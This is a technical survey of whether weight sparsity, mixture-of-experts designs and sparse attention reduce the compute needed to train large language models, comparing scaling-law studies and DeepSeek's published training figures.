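These figures hold the amount of text constant. An equal-cost network may also use less text, and in long runs that makes it stronger still. The following losses come from the fitted formula, for a sparse T5 with 85 million non-zero weights at 75 per cent sparsity:

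| Network | Weights | Training tokens | Relative cost | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 85 million | 65 billion | 2.1 | 1.63 |
| Small dense | 85 million | 65 billion | 1.0 | 1.75 |
| Full-size dense | 340 million | 65 billion | 4.0 | 1.55 |
| Equal-cost dense, small | 85 million | 138 billion | 2.1 | 1.70 |
| Equal-cost dense, medium | 181 million | 65 billion | 2.1 | 1.63 |
| Equal-cost dense, full-size | 340 million | 35 billion | 2.1 | 1.60 |

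The sparse run performs worse than a full-size dense run stopped about halfway. The sparse network is small and trains on more than 700 tokens per weight, far past the point where more text is the best use of computation. A larger sparse network trained on less text would also do better than this sparse run, but it would only match the dense one because the drawbacks of sparsity at this level roughly cancel its benefits.

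The sparse run does produce the best network with 85 million weights. Frantar and colleagues therefore define the optimal sparsity as the one with the lowest loss for a fixed number of non-zero weights and a fixed training budget. If the budget is measured in theoretical FLOPs, 50 per cent sparsity becomes optimal when training lasts two to three times the Chinchilla length. If it is measured in the FLOPs of the full-size network, training must last about 5 times the Chinchilla length for images and about 70 times for T5.

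Sparsity patterns that suit the hardware bring smaller gains. The 2:4 pattern was equivalent to having 1.56 times as many weights, about the same as unstructured 50 per cent sparsity. But keeping one weight in four was equivalent to having only 1.62 times as many, so raising sparsity from 50 to 75 per cent in this form adds almost no benefit.

Frantar and colleagues also applied their law to a 2022 claim by the chip company Cerebras that a sparse network could match a dense one about five times larger. The sparse network had been trained on more than five times as much text. For a comparable case, the law gives a loss of 1.54 for a dense network with a billion weights trained on 20 billion tokens, and 1.48 for an 80 per cent sparse network with 200 million non-zero weights trained on 100 billion tokens. But the dense network would reach 1.40 if it were also trained on 100 billion tokens.

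### Loss follows the average number of weights

Jin, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *The Journey Matters*, found a simpler description of networks that start dense and end sparse. They kept the Chinchilla law and replaced N with the average number of weights over the run:

L = A/N̄^α + B/D^β + E

Here N̄ is the parameter count averaged over all training steps. Training takes about 6N̄D FLOPs, so two runs with the same N̄ and the same text use the same theoretical compute, and under this law they also reach the same loss. Sparse pre-training then saves no training compute, but the final network is smaller than the average one during training and so takes less compute to use.

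The researchers first looked for the best way to prune, since a poor schedule would have put sparse models at a disadvantage. They tried more than 80 combinations of schedule, sparsity and training length. Spending a quarter of the computation on the dense network, half on gradual pruning and a quarter on the final sparse network gave the lowest loss or came within 0.01 of it. The sparsest networks did worse when the dense phase was too long, because they then had too little time to recover.

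A training step takes fewer FLOPs on a sparse network, so these shares of computation differ from the shares of tokens processed. In a run that ends at 80 per cent sparsity, the final quarter of the computation covers about half of the tokens. The network's average size over the run is 40 per cent of its starting size, or twice its final size. A dense network of equal quality, trained with the same amount of computation, would have twice as many weights as the final sparse network.

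Jin and colleagues fitted the law to 30 results from models that started with 58 to 468 million weights and ended at 0 to 80 per cent sparsity. They trained the models on 10 to 20 times the Chinchilla amount of text. The average error in predicted loss was 0.016, but at 60 per cent sparsity it was 0.03. For their middle-sized model, the best losses they report at the two training lengths are 2.83 and 2.77, so doubling the training lowered the loss by about 0.06. The 0.03 error is half of that, so it could hide a moderate decrease or increase in the compute needed for training.

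A direct comparison at a larger scale supports the law. A network that started with 1.14 billion weights and ended at 50 per cent sparsity scored 2.44, and a dense network with the same average number of weights during training scored 2.46. (The paper labels these figures perplexities, but they are in line with its losses.) On five tests of reasoning and common sense, the sparse network averaged 42.42 per cent and the dense network 42.45 per cent. At the end of training, the dense network had 1.34 times as many weights as the sparse one.

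The average network size during training only partly matches the gains that Frantar and colleagues measured. At 75 per cent sparsity, the average under their schedule is 2.1 times the final size, very close to the measured gain of 2.16. At 50 per cent, the average is 1.4 times the final size and the measured gain is 1.59. At 87.5 per cent, the average is 3.6 times and the gain is 2.63. The average predicts the gain well near the middle of this range but seems to overestimate it for very sparse networks.

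All these savings are also theoretical, because Jin and colleagues masked the pruned weights instead of skipping them. They estimate that the actual computation could be up to 1/(1 − S) times the amount they counted, where S is the sparsity, or up to five times at 80 per cent sparsity. For a whole run with an average density of 40 per cent, the factor would be about 2.5.

### When text runs short

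Wu and colleagues, who reported the saving of 8 to 10 times, instead limited the unique training text to 520 million, 1.3 billion or 2.6 billion tokens and trained on it for up to 16 passes. Their networks were sparse from the first step and followed SET's rule. They chose SET over RigL because the two performed similarly and RigL needed nearly twice as much compute.

Repeated text is worth less than fresh text, and the law accounts for this by replacing D with an effective amount of data:

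D′ = U + U · R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the amount of unique text, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R* determines how quickly repetitions lose their value. R* was 4.4 for dense networks and about 6.9 at 50 per cent sparsity. At these values, sixteen passes over 1.3 billion tokens are worth 6.8 billion fresh tokens to a dense network and 9.3 billion to a sparse one. Wu and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because sparse training spreads updates more widely, but they describe their law as empirical and offer no theory for it.

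In the fitted law, sparsity of 45 to 50 per cent gives the lowest loss, lower than any dense network can reach on the same text. Sparsity of about 60 to 70 per cent matches the best dense loss with the least training compute. With 1.3 billion unique tokens, the sparse network needs 0.68 billion non-zero weights to do this, compared with 2.60 billion for the dense network, and an eighth of the training FLOPs.

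The dense network in this comparison is an unusual choice because it has the lowest loss that dense training can reach on the available text, however much compute that takes. Close to that minimum, the loss hardly changes with size or training time, so the last small improvement takes a very large amount of compute. In Wu and colleagues' own measurements, a dense network with 960 million weights had a perplexity of 19.71 after one pass over 2.6 billion tokens, and one with 480 million had 20.13. Accepting a perplexity 2 per cent higher would have halved the training compute without any sparsity.

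The factor of 8 to 10 also appears to count theoretical FLOPs. Wu and colleagues give two definitions, 6ND with only the non-zero weights in N, and 6ND/(1 − S), which counts the FLOPs of the full-size network. They use the first by default. At 60 to 70 per cent sparsity, the second gives a sparse run 2.5 to 3.3 times as many FLOPs, and the saving shrinks to roughly threefold. Little of that remaining saving comes from sparsity. The sparse network has a dense-equivalent size of 1.7 billion weights, smaller than the 2.60 billion of the dense network it is compared with, and it trains for a shorter time. A dense network of 1.7 billion weights with the same training would save as many executed FLOPs, though it would presumably have a slightly higher loss.

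The law fits the data well, with an R² of 0.98 on the runs used for fitting and 0.91 on others. Refitting it with one sparsity level left out at a time kept the estimated saving between 7 and 11 times. But the cases with 13 and 130 billion unique tokens extrapolate from runs with at most 2.6 billion. The largest case compares a sparse network with a dense one of 320 billion weights trained on 130 billion unique tokens, less than one token per weight. Stronger regularisation (training rules that discourage memorising) and combining several models can also help dense networks when text is scarce. Wu and colleagues mention both, but their dense runs do not appear to use either.

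### Why Jin and Wu reach different answers

The results differ partly because the papers use different baselines. Jin and colleagues compare a sparse run with a dense run that uses the same compute, while Wu and colleagues compare it with the best dense run regardless of compute. Another reason is that sparse networks gain more from repeated text than dense ones do. Frantar and colleagues, who studied fresh text because it is the hardest test for sparsity, had suggested that sparsity might be especially practical when data is limited.

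A third difference, which remains even when the training text is not repeated, is that Jin and colleagues' networks are dense for the first quarter of the computation, while Wu and colleagues' are sparse throughout. The coefficients that Wu and colleagues fitted to runs without repetition imply that a network at 50 per cent sparsity matches a dense one with about 1.6 times as many weights, and that one at 75 per cent matches a dense one with about 2.0 times as many. These gains are close to those Frantar and colleagues measured, but without the compute-intensive dense phase. They would reduce theoretical FLOPs by nearly 40 per cent at 50 per cent sparsity and by about half at 75 per cent.

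The rule about average size implies no gain here, because a network that is sparse throughout training has an average size equal to its final size. Jin and colleagues tested the rule only on networks that start dense, so it may not apply to this case. If it does, one of the two results is wrong. The most direct measurement does not resolve this, because Wu and colleagues report two different perplexities for the sparse network. For a network of 1.92 billion weights trained on 5.2 billion fresh tokens, they list a perplexity of 17.40 when dense and 17.19 at 75 per cent sparsity, but the accompanying text gives 18.15 for the sparse one.

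The two teams' disagreement over fresh text disappears when compute is counted in executed FLOPs. At 50 per cent sparsity, a masked run takes twice the compute of training the small dense network and matches a dense network with 1.6 times as many weights. At 75 per cent, it takes four times the compute and matches one with about 2.0 times as many. By either team's figures, a developer with plenty of text and ordinary software would do better to train a dense network. With hardware that skips zeros, the same developer might save up to about half the compute, if Wu and colleagues' fit is right.

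Shortages of training text could become more common. Wu and colleagues cite estimates that the supply of high-quality human text grows by about 3 per cent a year, while the amount used in training has roughly quadrupled each year.

### Pruning a large model or training a small one

A developer who wants a small model can also prune a large one that already exists. Frantar and colleagues compared this with pruning during a new training run. They trained image transformers on 16 billion images, then pruned them with a further 5.6 per cent of that budget. To reach the same quality at 50 or 75 per cent sparsity, a new run would need four to five times as much data as the pruning stage, but only about a quarter as much as the original training and pruning combined. Pruning after training therefore uses less data only if the trained model already exists.

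Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, tested the same choice on a larger language model. They trained an 8-billion-weight model with the Llama 3.1 design on 200 billion tokens, removed half of its weights with each of six methods, and retrained each pruned model on 50 billion more tokens. They also trained networks of the same shape as the pruned models from random starting values, once on the 50 billion tokens and once on all 250 billion.

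When the pruned and new networks each trained on 50 billion tokens, the pruned networks did better for every pruning method. Their advantage shrank as the researchers removed more weights and disappeared at about 81 per cent. When the new network trained on all 250 billion tokens, the result depended on the method. Networks with individual weights pruned still did slightly better, with perplexities of 8.37 and 8.44 compared with 8.57 and 8.59. Networks with whole layers removed did worse than new ones, at 9.41 compared with 9.01. Xu and colleagues conclude that fine-grained pruning gives a network a benefit that training on more text can't replace. Their perplexity results for the 2:4 pattern don't support this, since the new networks did better by 0.25 and 0.55. FLAP, one method that removes channels, still did clearly better than training a new network, by 0.85.

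Training on equal amounts of text also does not mean using equal compute. By the 6ND estimate, training the large model and retraining the pruned one takes about 1.1 × 10²² FLOPs in total. Training a dense network with 4.5 billion weights on 250 billion tokens takes only about 60 per cent of that, so with equal compute it could train on about 400 billion. For a developer who would have to train the large model first, the comparison therefore makes pruning look better than it is.

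Long training also makes a model harder to prune. *CAST* (2025) studies how to retrain language models into sparse patterns that hardware can use. It estimates that the amount of text a sparse model needs to match its dense original rises roughly in proportion to the number of tokens per weight used to train the original. Small models, which developers train far beyond the Chinchilla point, are therefore among those that need the most retraining to become sparse without loss.

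### Sparse models that cost far more than dense ones

OpenAI has trained much sparser transformers to make their steps simpler and easier to trace, rather than to save compute or energy (*Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, 2025). In an ordinary network, each neuron connects to thousands of others and takes part in many unrelated tasks. If almost all the weights are zero, a researcher can follow the few connections that remain.

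Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained sparse transformers on Python code. In the sparsest, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. For 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, they looked for the smallest part of the network that could do the task alone. These parts were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense network with the same loss. The part for quotation marks had only 12 nodes and 9 connections.

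Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and to run as dense models of comparable ability. They consider such networks unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities.

Their training method accounts for much of this. It starts with a dense model and usually takes the first half of the run to reach the final sparsity. After every update it keeps only the largest weights in each matrix, so it needs the gradients of all weights at every step. This limits the saving in compute to two thirds, even on a machine that skips every zero. Many neurons also end up inactive, which wastes training.

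Gao and colleagues expect improvements from better software and from computing the full gradients less often, as RigL does. They chose their method to make networks understandable, so the multiple is weak evidence about networks at 50 or 75 per cent sparsity. But it is evidence against the idea that more zeros always reduce the compute needed for training. The other studies also found that gains level off well before 90 per cent.

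### How far these experiments are from the frontier

Training Grok 4 took about 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. The largest runs in the studies of equal cost were tens of thousands to millions of times smaller:

| Study | FLOPs in the largest run | Grok 4 as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Frantar and colleagues | less than 0.9 × 10²⁰ | about 5 million |
| Wu and colleagues, fitted runs | at most 2.4 × 10²⁰ | about 1.8 million |
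| Jin and colleagues | 6.8 × 10²⁰ | about 650,000 |
| Xu and colleagues, whole process | 1.1 × 10²² | about 40,000 |

The counts are theoretical. The figure for Frantar and colleagues is derived from another paper, in which Jin and colleagues say they used over five times as much compute. The run by Xu and colleagues is the closest to the frontier, but most of its computation went into dense training.

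Scaling laws for sparse training have held up in some tests on models larger than those they were fitted to. Frantar and colleagues closely predicted the loss of a sparse T5 almost seven times larger than any in their fit, and Wu and colleagues did the same for networks up to four times larger than those in theirs. A frontier developer would have to extrapolate much further. These fits are already off by a few hundredths in the loss at small scale, and an error of that size would be enough to turn a modest saving in compute into an increase.

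## Using only part of the network for each token

Weight sparsity remains untested at the frontier, but developers already train very large models as mixtures of experts, which leave most of their blocks idle for each token. Training DeepSeek-V3, a mixture of experts, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, some 300 times as many as the largest run in the studies of weight sparsity. Sparse attention, a newer technique, skips pairs of tokens instead of weights.

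### How the router chooses experts

Each layer of a transformer contains attention and a feed-forward block, which processes every token separately. A mixture-of-experts replaces the feed-forward block with many blocks of the same kind. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek (2024) describes what happens to one token, whose activations form a list of numbers u:

1. The router holds a list eᵢ for each expert i. It multiplies u and eᵢ entry by entry, adds up the products and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1, written sᵢ = sigmoid(u · eᵢ).
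2. The K experts with the highest scores run. In V3, K is 8.
3. The router divides each chosen expert's score by the sum of the chosen scores. This gives weights gᵢ that add up to 1.
4. The layer multiplies each chosen expert's output by its weight and adds up the results. It also adds u itself and the output of any shared experts, which run for every token.

output = u + F_shared(u) + Σ gᵢ · Fᵢ(u)

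Suppose four experts score 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, and K is 2. The first two run, with weights of 0.9/1.5 = 0.6 and 0.6/1.5 = 0.4.

The router needs very little computation. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek, 2026) gives the dimensions of V4-Flash, a later and smaller model. In each layer, the router chooses six of 256 experts for each token, and one shared expert also runs. Scoring all 256 takes about 2 million FLOPs per token, while running the seven active experts takes about 350 million.

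The backward pass saves as much as the forward pass. An idle expert contributes nothing to the output for a token, so the gradient of its weights for that token is exactly zero and the chip can skip computing it. RigL, by contrast, sometimes needs the gradients of absent weights. Training a mixture-of-experts therefore takes about 6 FLOPs per active parameter per token. One drawback is that training gives the router no information about how well an idle expert would have handled the token.

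### Keeping the load even

If the router sends most tokens to a few experts, the others learn little. An uneven load also wastes time when the experts are on different chips. Suppose eight chips hold one expert each, and one expert receives a quarter of the tokens instead of an eighth. Its chip takes twice as long as it would with an even load, and the other seven have to wait.

The usual remedy is to add a penalty for uneven loads to the loss. A strong penalty makes the model worse, because training then has to serve two aims at once. For V3, DeepSeek relied mainly on a correction bᵢ for each expert, which the router adds to the score only when it chooses which experts run. After every training step, the software lowers the correction of overloaded experts and raises that of underloaded ones by a small fixed amount. In the example above, the corrections might eventually look like this:

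| Expert | Score | Correction | Score used for choosing | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.4 | idle |
| B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.2 | +0.3 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.1 | +0.1 | 0.2 | idle |

Expert A has been chosen too often, so the token goes to B and C. The weights given to B and C still come from the original scores. According to DeepSeek, this method gave better models than penalties alone, and the load stayed even enough that V3 never dropped a token during training. V3 still used a very small penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

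### Why whole blocks suit GPUs, and what they cost

A chip needs only a short list of experts for each token, whereas with scattered zeros it has to look up the position of every remaining weight. It collects the tokens for one expert into a matrix and multiplies that by the expert's weights, a dense multiplication that Tensor Cores do well. V4-Flash processed up to 75.5 million tokens per training step, so each expert received about 1.8 million on average, spread over many chips.

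The first drawback is memory use, since the cluster has to store every expert, including those not used for a given token. During training, each weight also needs space for its gradient and the running averages used by the update rule. At 12 bytes per weight in total, V3 needs about 8 terabytes, which would fill 100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. A dense model with 37 billion weights, the number V3 uses for each token, would need less than half a terabyte.

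The second drawback is communication. The experts are spread over many chips, so each token's activations have to be sent to the chosen experts and the results sent back. In V3, this took about as long as the computation. DeepSeek's engineers wrote software that runs the two at the same time, and they restricted each token to experts on at most four servers. They also set aside 20 of the 132 processors on each chip to manage the traffic. For V4, DeepSeek reports that communication within an expert layer takes less time than computation and can be done entirely while the computation runs.

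Routing can also make training unstable. While training V4, DeepSeek's team saw sudden rises in the loss. They traced these to extreme values in the expert layers, which the router seemed to make worse. One remedy was to choose the experts with a slightly older copy of the router. This added about 20 per cent to the running time, so the software switched it on only after a spike, and the time added over the whole run was negligible.

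### DeepSeek-V3 in FLOPs and dollars

V3 has 671 billion weights, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Using the active parameters for N, 6ND gives

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs

Counting all the weights gives 6.0 × 10²⁵, which is 18 times as much. This is the compute needed to train a dense model with 671 billion weights, which would apply all of them to every token and would almost certainly reach a lower loss than V3 on the same text. The relevant comparison is with a dense model that is only as good as V3. That model would be much smaller, so V3's saving in compute is less than 18-fold.

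DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower connections that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market. It lists the time for each stage and assumes a rental price of $2 per hour:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Main training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

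The total covers only the official training of V3 and, according to DeepSeek, excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. At the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, final runs accounted for less than a quarter of spending on research compute, so the whole project may have cost several times as much.

Sparsity is only one reason for the low price. DeepSeek also did most of the matrix multiplication with 8-bit numbers, for which the H100's peak speed is twice as high as for 16-bit numbers, and a dense model could have done the same. Dividing the 6ND count by the GPU-hours for the main stage gives about 340 trillion FLOPs per second on each chip, which is 35 per cent of the 16-bit peak.

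### Early comparisons with dense models

Google researchers made some of the first large comparisons of sparse and dense models. *Switch Transformers* (2021) compares Switch-Base, a mixture-of-experts, with T5-Large, a dense model that uses 3.5 times as many FLOPs per token. Switch-Base reached the same quality 2.5 times as fast. It also needed less text, so it used less than 1/3.5 of the total FLOPs. Training time fell by less than the number of operations, so the chips must have performed fewer operations per second on the sparse model.

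GLaM, a Google model from the same year, had about seven times as many weights as GPT-3 but used at most 95 billion of them, or 8 per cent, for any token. According to *GLaM* (2021), training it took about a third of the electricity used for GPT-3 and gave a better model. A shorter run that roughly matched GPT-3 took a sixth. Google used its own TPU-v4 chips, while GPT-3 was trained on V100s, an older NVIDIA chip, so these ratios combine the effects of sparsity and hardware. Combining the energy figures with the weight counts in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* makes it possible to separate the number of operations from the energy each one took:

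| | GPT-3 | GLaM, full run | GLaM, shorter run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 175 billion | 95 billion | 95 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 600 billion | 280 billion |
| FLOPs (6ND) | 3.2 × 10²³ | 3.4 × 10²³ | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| Electricity | 1,287 MWh | 456 MWh | 213 MWh |
| Electricity per 10²¹ FLOPs | 4.1 MWh | 1.3 MWh | 1.3 MWh |

The full GLaM run took slightly more FLOPs than GPT-3, so all of its energy saving came from using about a third as much electricity per operation, which reflects chips, software and data centres. Sparsity may explain why the full run produced a better model than GPT-3. The shorter run's sixfold energy saving came from performing half as many operations and using a third as much electricity for each.

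Even the factor of 2 is only partly due to sparsity, because the two models were trained on different text and GPT-3 was trained on too little for its size. It had fewer than two tokens per weight, whereas the optimum under the Chinchilla law is about 20, so a better proportioned dense model could also have matched it with fewer FLOPs. The dense models that the GLaM team trained itself are a cleaner comparison. They used similar FLOPs per token to the sparse models but needed significantly more text to reach the same scores.

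### How much compute experts save at equal loss

Newer studies train many sparse and dense models in the same way and fit scaling laws to the results. In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) held training FLOPs constant and varied the share of idle experts. At every FLOP budget they tried, the loss fell as this share rose. The best sparse models had more total parameters than the best dense ones but fewer active parameters, so they could train on more text for the same FLOPs.

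If memory limits the total number of weights, however, the best sparsity is intermediate, because activating too few of them leaves too little computation for each token. The best sparsity is higher for larger models and lower for larger training budgets.

In *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), Tian, Chen and colleagues at the Chinese company Ant Group measured the saving as "efficiency leverage", the FLOPs that a dense model needs to reach a given loss divided by the FLOPs that a mixture-of-experts model needs. A leverage of 2 means the mixture-of-experts model needs half the compute. They trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion weights. At the same compute per token, the loss kept falling as the active share of experts shrank, down to 0.8 per cent, the lowest they tested. Splitting the experts into smaller ones lowered the loss up to a point, then raised it.

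They tested their formula on a larger pair of models, which both trained on the same trillion tokens. Ling-mini-beta, the sparse one, finished with a slightly lower loss and slightly better test scores than a dense model with 6.1 billion weights. Tian and colleagues also cite an older pair, in which DeepSeekMoE performed about as well as a dense model with 7 billion weights:

| Sparse model | All weights | Active parameters | All ÷ active | Dense model of similar quality | FLOPs saved |
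|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE | 16 billion | 2.8 billion | 5.7 | 7 billion | 2.5-fold |
| Ling-mini-beta | 17.5 billion | 0.85 billion | 21 | 6.1 billion | 7-fold |

In both cases the saving is less than half the ratio of total to active weights. If V3 also saved a factor of seven, an equally good dense model would have about 260 billion weights. Training it would take about 19 million GPU-hours, or $37 million at DeepSeek's price, assuming the chips ran as efficiently as they did for V3.

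The saving might be larger at V3's scale, because Tian and colleagues found that the leverage grows with compute. For Ling-mini-beta's design, their formula predicts a leverage of about 7 at 10²² FLOPs and about 12 at V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴. The second figure is a long extrapolation, since V3 took more than 600 times as much compute as Ling-mini-beta, and it depends on the leverage continuing to grow. A theoretical paper, *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), describes conditions in which extra experts mainly change the scaling law's constants, not its exponents. Under those conditions, sparsity would reduce compute by roughly the same factor at any scale.

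Even the lower estimates are well above the savings from weight sparsity, which were at most about twofold when training text was plentiful. One likely reason is that a mixture-of-experts can use different weights for different tokens, so it can store far more weights than it applies to any one token, while a network with a sparse mask applies the same few weights to every token.

However, models with the same loss can differ in ability. When Abnar and colleagues compared trained models on several kinds of tasks, loss predicted the results for language understanding and world knowledge regardless of sparsity. For reading comprehension, sparser models did worse than denser ones with the same loss. They suggest that reading comprehension tasks depend on the amount of computation per token, and found that writing out intermediate steps helped sparse models more than dense ones. Savings measured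 at equal loss may therefore be overstated for some uses.

All these estimates count theoretical FLOPs. In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, Amazon researchers Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) also considered how long training takes on a real cluster. They fitted a scaling law to about 150 training runs and combined it with a model of how fast NVIDIA's B200 chips would train each design. The sparsest design was best when they counted only FLOPs, as in the earlier studies. But on 512 chips it needed 1.7 times as long per FLOP as the least sparse design, and the design with the smallest experts needed 2.66 times as long as the one with the largest.

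When Sarkar and colleagues fixed the number of chips and days instead of the FLOPs, the best designs left between 91.5 and 96.3 per cent of the weights unused for each token. Four actual training runs, with up to 250 billion weights, supported the approach. A model with small experts was ahead for much of the training when judged by FLOPs, but a larger model with bigger experts overtook it much earlier when judged by hardware time, because the larger model used the chips more fully.

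If a 1.7-fold penalty applied to Tian and colleagues' sevenfold saving, it would leave a fourfold saving in chip time. This is only a rough guide, since Sarkar and colleagues compared sparse designs with each other, not with a dense model. They also describe the software they modelled as fairly basic.

### Skipping pairs of tokens

Leaving experts idle doesn't reduce the work of comparing pairs of tokens in attention, which grows with the square of the text length. For texts of a million tokens, by the earlier formula, n/(12d), these comparisons add about 1,000 per cent to the operations of a dense transformer with a width of 8,192. The percentage is higher in a mixture-of-experts model, because its other layers do less work.

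Sparse attention lets each token read only some of the earlier ones. DeepSeek's V4 models combine several ways of doing this:

- A compression step merges every four tokens into one entry. A small component called an indexer scores the entries, and each token then reads only the best ones, 512 in V4-Flash and 1,024 in V4-Pro.
- Other layers merge every 128 tokens into one entry and read all of these.
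- Both kinds of layer also read the most recent 128 tokens in full.

In V4-Flash, the last token of a million-token text attends to 640 items in the first kind of layer and about 8,000 in the second, instead of a million.

The indexer still has to score all 250,000 compressed entries. With V4-Flash's dimensions, this takes about one thirty-second as many operations as full attention and uses 4-bit numbers, but the number of operations still grows with the square of the text's length. *HyScale* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this selection becomes the bottleneck when training on very long texts. Their software made training GLM-5.1, a Chinese language model, 2.07 times faster at a million tokens. The software it was compared with also used sparse attention, so this figure does not measure the savings over full attention.

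The savings in training depend on how the model learns which tokens to read. *LazyFlash* (2026) argues that DeepSeek's original method saves no training time, because the indexer learns by imitating full attention, which the chip must therefore still compute. That objection seems to apply to only part of the V4 run. V4-Flash used full attention for the first trillion of its 32 trillion training tokens. It switched to sparse attention when the training texts reached 64,000 tokens in length, after a short stage to prepare the indexer, and kept it for the rest of the run. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that DeepSeek trained a later model with sparse attention from the start, on texts of 64,000 tokens. Neither report gives the training time saved. The savings DeepSeek has published are for running the finished model. For example, V4-Pro uses 73 per cent fewer FLOPs per token than its predecessor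 V3.2 at a context length of a million tokens.

LazyFlash keeps the forward pass dense and skips pairs only in the backward pass. In fine-tuning on long texts and speech, this sped up training by a factor of up to 1.7 with no loss of quality.

Other experiments suggest that sparse attention does little harm to the model. In *Hierarchical Sparse Attention Done Right* (2026), a model with 1.4 billion weights, trained from scratch on 300 billion tokens, had almost the same perplexity as a model with full attention, although it attended to fewer than half as many tokens. In *Latent Sparse Attention* (2026), the losses of several sparse methods and full attention differ by at most 0.004. This is a weaker test, because each token could attend to about 2,560 others in texts of only 4,096. *Out of the Memory Barrier* (2026) also reports little effect on the loss when training at context lengths of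 256,000 and a million tokens, though one run at a million became slightly unstable near the end.

Sparse attention saves more over a whole run when more of the training uses long texts. For V3, the extension to longer texts took only 4 per cent of the GPU-hours, so even a perfect method could have saved little more than that. Sparse attention could save much more when a model trains on texts of 64,000 tokens from the start, as V4.1-Flash did.

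### Faster reinforcement learning

Long texts are also common in reinforcement learning, which developers use to train models that reason step by step. The model generates many long answers, a program checks them, and an update makes the successful ones more likely. Generating the answers usually accounts for over 70 per cent of the cost of each training step.

In *Sparrow*, Zhou, Sadhukhan and colleagues (2026) used sparse attention to generate text and full attention to update the model on that text. The sparse version can produce different words than the dense version would, and if the two differ too much, training collapses.

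For each token, Zhou and colleagues measured how far the two versions' probabilities for the next word overlapped, where 1 means they are identical. The average overlap was a poor predictor of collapse. For a model with 1.7 billion weights, training was stable when each token could read 4,096 others and collapsed at 2,560, but the average fell only from 0.977 to 0.968. Most tokens matched almost perfectly in both cases, and a small minority caused the collapse. The team therefore looked at the fifth percentile, the level that the worst 5 per cent of tokens fall below. Training remained stable if this was about 0.86 or higher. Because the overlap falls as an answer gets longer, their method lets each token read more of the text as the answer grows.

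They tested the method on four sizes of Qwen3, an open-weight model from Alibaba, with answers of up to 37,000 tokens:

| Weights | Speedup in writing answers | Speedup of the whole step |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 2.21 | 1.97 |
| 4 billion | 2.41 | 2.11 |
| 8 billion | 2.06 | 1.81 |
| 14 billion | 1.48 | 1.35 |

These times were measured on four H200 chips. Scores on mathematics competitions were about the same as with full attention, although the smallest model lost one to three points on some.

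The gain was smallest for the largest model. Zhou and colleagues say this is because attention makes up a smaller part of the work in larger models, and because larger models have to read more tokens to keep the same overlap. Frontier models are far larger than 14 billion weights, so they may gain less, unless their answers are also much longer. The effect on total training compute depends on how much reinforcement learning a developer does. All of V3's post-training took 0.2 per cent of its GPU-hours, but DeepSeek has scaled up this stage for its newer models.

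### How widely developers use these designs

Mixture-of-experts has become the standard design for large open-weight models. Tian and colleagues called it dominant in 2025. Besides DeepSeek, Ant Group uses it in its Ling models and Moonshot AI in Kimi K2. DeepSeek's own models have become sparser over time:

| Model | All weights | Active parameters | Active share | Training tokens | FLOPs (6ND) |
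|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Flash (2026) | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| V4.1-Flash (2026) | 552 billion | 16 billion | 2.9% | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ |

V4.1-Flash uses 16 billion weights to generate text but only 8 billion to process a prompt. The table assumes 16 billion for training and leaves out a separate lookup memory with 196 billion weights. V3 and V4-Flash fall within the range of sparsity that Sarkar and colleagues found best for their clusters. The other two are slightly sparser, perhaps because DeepSeek's software overlaps more of the communication with computation.

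Sparse attention is newer but has also spread quickly. Deng and colleagues say that the kind with a learned indexer has been widely adopted in production since DeepSeek-V3.2.

Less is known about closed models. Google has said that its Gemini 2.5 models are mixtures of experts. But without the total and active parameter counts of the largest closed models, outsiders cannot work out how much compute those models save by being sparse.

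## Whether fewer operations mean faster training

The length of a training run depends on how many operations it needs and on how fast the chips perform them:

time = FLOPs ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation)

*The Framework Tax* (Fernandez, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) defines utilisation as the FLOP/s a program achieves divided by the chip's theoretical peak. At 40 per cent utilisation, 1,000 H100s take 29 days to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOPs. A sparse version with a tenth of the operations would take 3 days at the same utilisation, but 29 days if utilisation fell to 4 per cent. Software that only simulates sparsity with a mask saves no time, because the chips still perform every operation.

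### Multiplying matrices in tiles

A GPU keeps weights and activations in a large main memory, which holds 80 gigabytes on an H100, and copies small pieces of them into much faster memory next to its cores to compute on them. To multiply two matrices, the software divides the output into tiles of, for example, 128 by 128 numbers. For each tile, it loads a block of weights and a matching block of activations, multiplies them, adds the result to the tile and repeats with the next pair. Every number it loads contributes to 128 outputs, so the chip spends little time loading per multiplication.

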